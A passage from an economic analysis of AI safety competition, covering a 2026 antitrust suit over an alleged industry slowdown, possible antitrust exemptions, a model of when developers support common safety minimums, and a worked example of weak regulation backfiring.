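Four subscribers brought such a case on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying users in the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

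The plaintiffs allege that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the other leaders replied publicly. Altman's reply is the clearest case of one developer matching another, and the lawsuit depends on whether such an exchange is also an agreement. Huamani wrote the day after the filing, before the companies had commented or a court had tested the claims.

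The complaint fits the model of strictness in one respect. A subscriber who dislikes one company's caution can switch to another, but if all four slow down together, she has nowhere better to go. Joint tightening therefore loses each developer few customers, but it might harm those who stay. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation, so they don't object to every kind of common rule.

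Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and suggested in his essay that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He said officials wouldn't need to take part in them. Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but didn't think OpenAI had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

The two positions are compatible if they concern different steps. A company can admit outside evaluators without asking its rivals, so Altman is right that this needs no waiver. Agreeing on a maximum pace of development is much riskier. The lawsuit, which came six days after both men spoke, suggests that Amodei's caution was reasonable.

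Felstead had proposed several remedies in March. Congress could amend a law that gives joint research more lenient antitrust treatment but currently excludes agreements to restrict output. It could also create an exemption like the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Without Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

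### A common minimum as a test

A rule that binds every developer can test the kink, because customers can't avoid the precaution by switching models. In the worked example, a developer tightens alone only if *H* is above 8, but supports a rule for everyone if *H* is above 3. If developers' *H* falls between those limits, they should support the rule, and standards should rise with little loss of business.

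AI developers have a mixed record of supporting common rules. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it passed. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, and Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, still thinks it was better. The lobbying suggests that developers were not eager for a common rule, though they may have objected to particular provisions, such as liability, rather than to having a rule at all.

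OpenAI's change of mind fits the model better. An accident that raised OpenAI's *H* from 2 to 4 would have turned it from an opponent of the rule into a supporter.

Even if every developer supported a rule, that would be weak evidence of a kink. Suppose rivals never react, so there is no kink and a developer with an *H* of 4.5 gains by loosening. It would still support a law that made everyone stricter, because it would lose 100,000 customers under the law, compared with 600,000 if it tightened alone. Support for a common rule therefore shows that a developer fears losing business to its rivals, but not that it expects them to match a loosening.

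We would learn more from the repeal of a rule. In the earlier case, where *H* is 12 minus the current standard, a full kink keeps any shared standard from 4 to 9 in place. If a law raised the standard from 5 to 8 and Congress then repealed it, developers would stay at 8 because each would expect the others to match a cut. If rivals didn't react to cuts at all, the standard would fall to 4.

Congress may provide a chance to test this. A draft bill in the House would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The House bill would be the cleaner test if it put little in place of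 the state laws. Even then, developers might keep their standards because European law would still apply.

No existing law requires stricter refusals, so nobody can yet check whether customers put up with a refusal more readily when every model makes it. The rule would also have to cover every model customers could switch to. If a fifth of those who would otherwise switch could still go to an exempt developer, each regulated developer would lose 200,000 customers instead of 100,000, and would support the rule only if *H* were above 4. Such switching is likely because anyone can download and modify some models.

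### When a weak rule backfires

A common minimum can also make AI less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies that are partners rather than rivals. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system and invests in its performance and safety. A specialist then adapts the system for a field such as medicine or law, adding to both its performance and its safety, and the two companies share the revenue.

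This example keeps only the safety part of their model. Each company earns 10 for every point of safety in the finished product, and adding *x* points costs a company *x*². With no regulation, each adds 5 points, so the product has 10 and each company makes a profit of 100 − 25 = 75.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 8 points of safety. The product already has 10, but this law lowers its safety to 8. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 8 regardless, so it adds no safety and makes 80 instead of 75. The specialist has to add all 8 points itself and makes only 80 − 64 = 16, which is still better than leaving the market.

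| Minimum required by law | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| 8 from the specialist's product | 0 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| 8 from the developer's model | 8 | 5 | 13 | 66 | 105 |
| 8 from the developer's model, 16 from the product | 8 | 8 | 16 | 96 | 96 |

In this example, the rule backfires if the minimum is between 7.5 and 10. Below 7.5, the developer earns more by investing as before. Above 10, the law requires more safety than the market would have supplied. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs rise with the square of investment, as they do here, and the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule, then some weak rule of this kind backfires. A rule aimed only at the developer doesn't backfire.

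The last row shows their more hopeful result, in which suitable minimums for both companies let both earn more. Without a law, each company invests too little because its partner gets half the benefit. With the minimums, each can trust the other to do its share. Laufer and colleagues describe such regulation as a commitment device. A common rule would work similarly for developers at a kink, who would like to be stricter but don't trust their rivals to follow.

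SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code all regulate the developer, so this kind of backfiring shouldn't affect them much. The danger is greater with rules about how people use AI. The EU plans to regulate systems for certain high-risk purposes, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed some of those rules until December 2027. Many companies subject to those rules will be building on someone else's model. If the requirements are weak, the model's developer could leave more of the safety work to these companies.

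Since the model has no rival developers, it can't show whether a weak law would lower a standard held up by a kink. But a weak law could do so by reducing *H*, because a developer that meets the legal minimum may find it easier to defend itself in court or in the press after an accident. If *H* fell from 4.5 to 2.5 for everyone, each developer would gain by loosening its standard even if all the others followed, and standards would drop towards the minimum. The law's fines would discourage this, but American fines of $1 million to $3 million may be too small to offset the fall in *H*.
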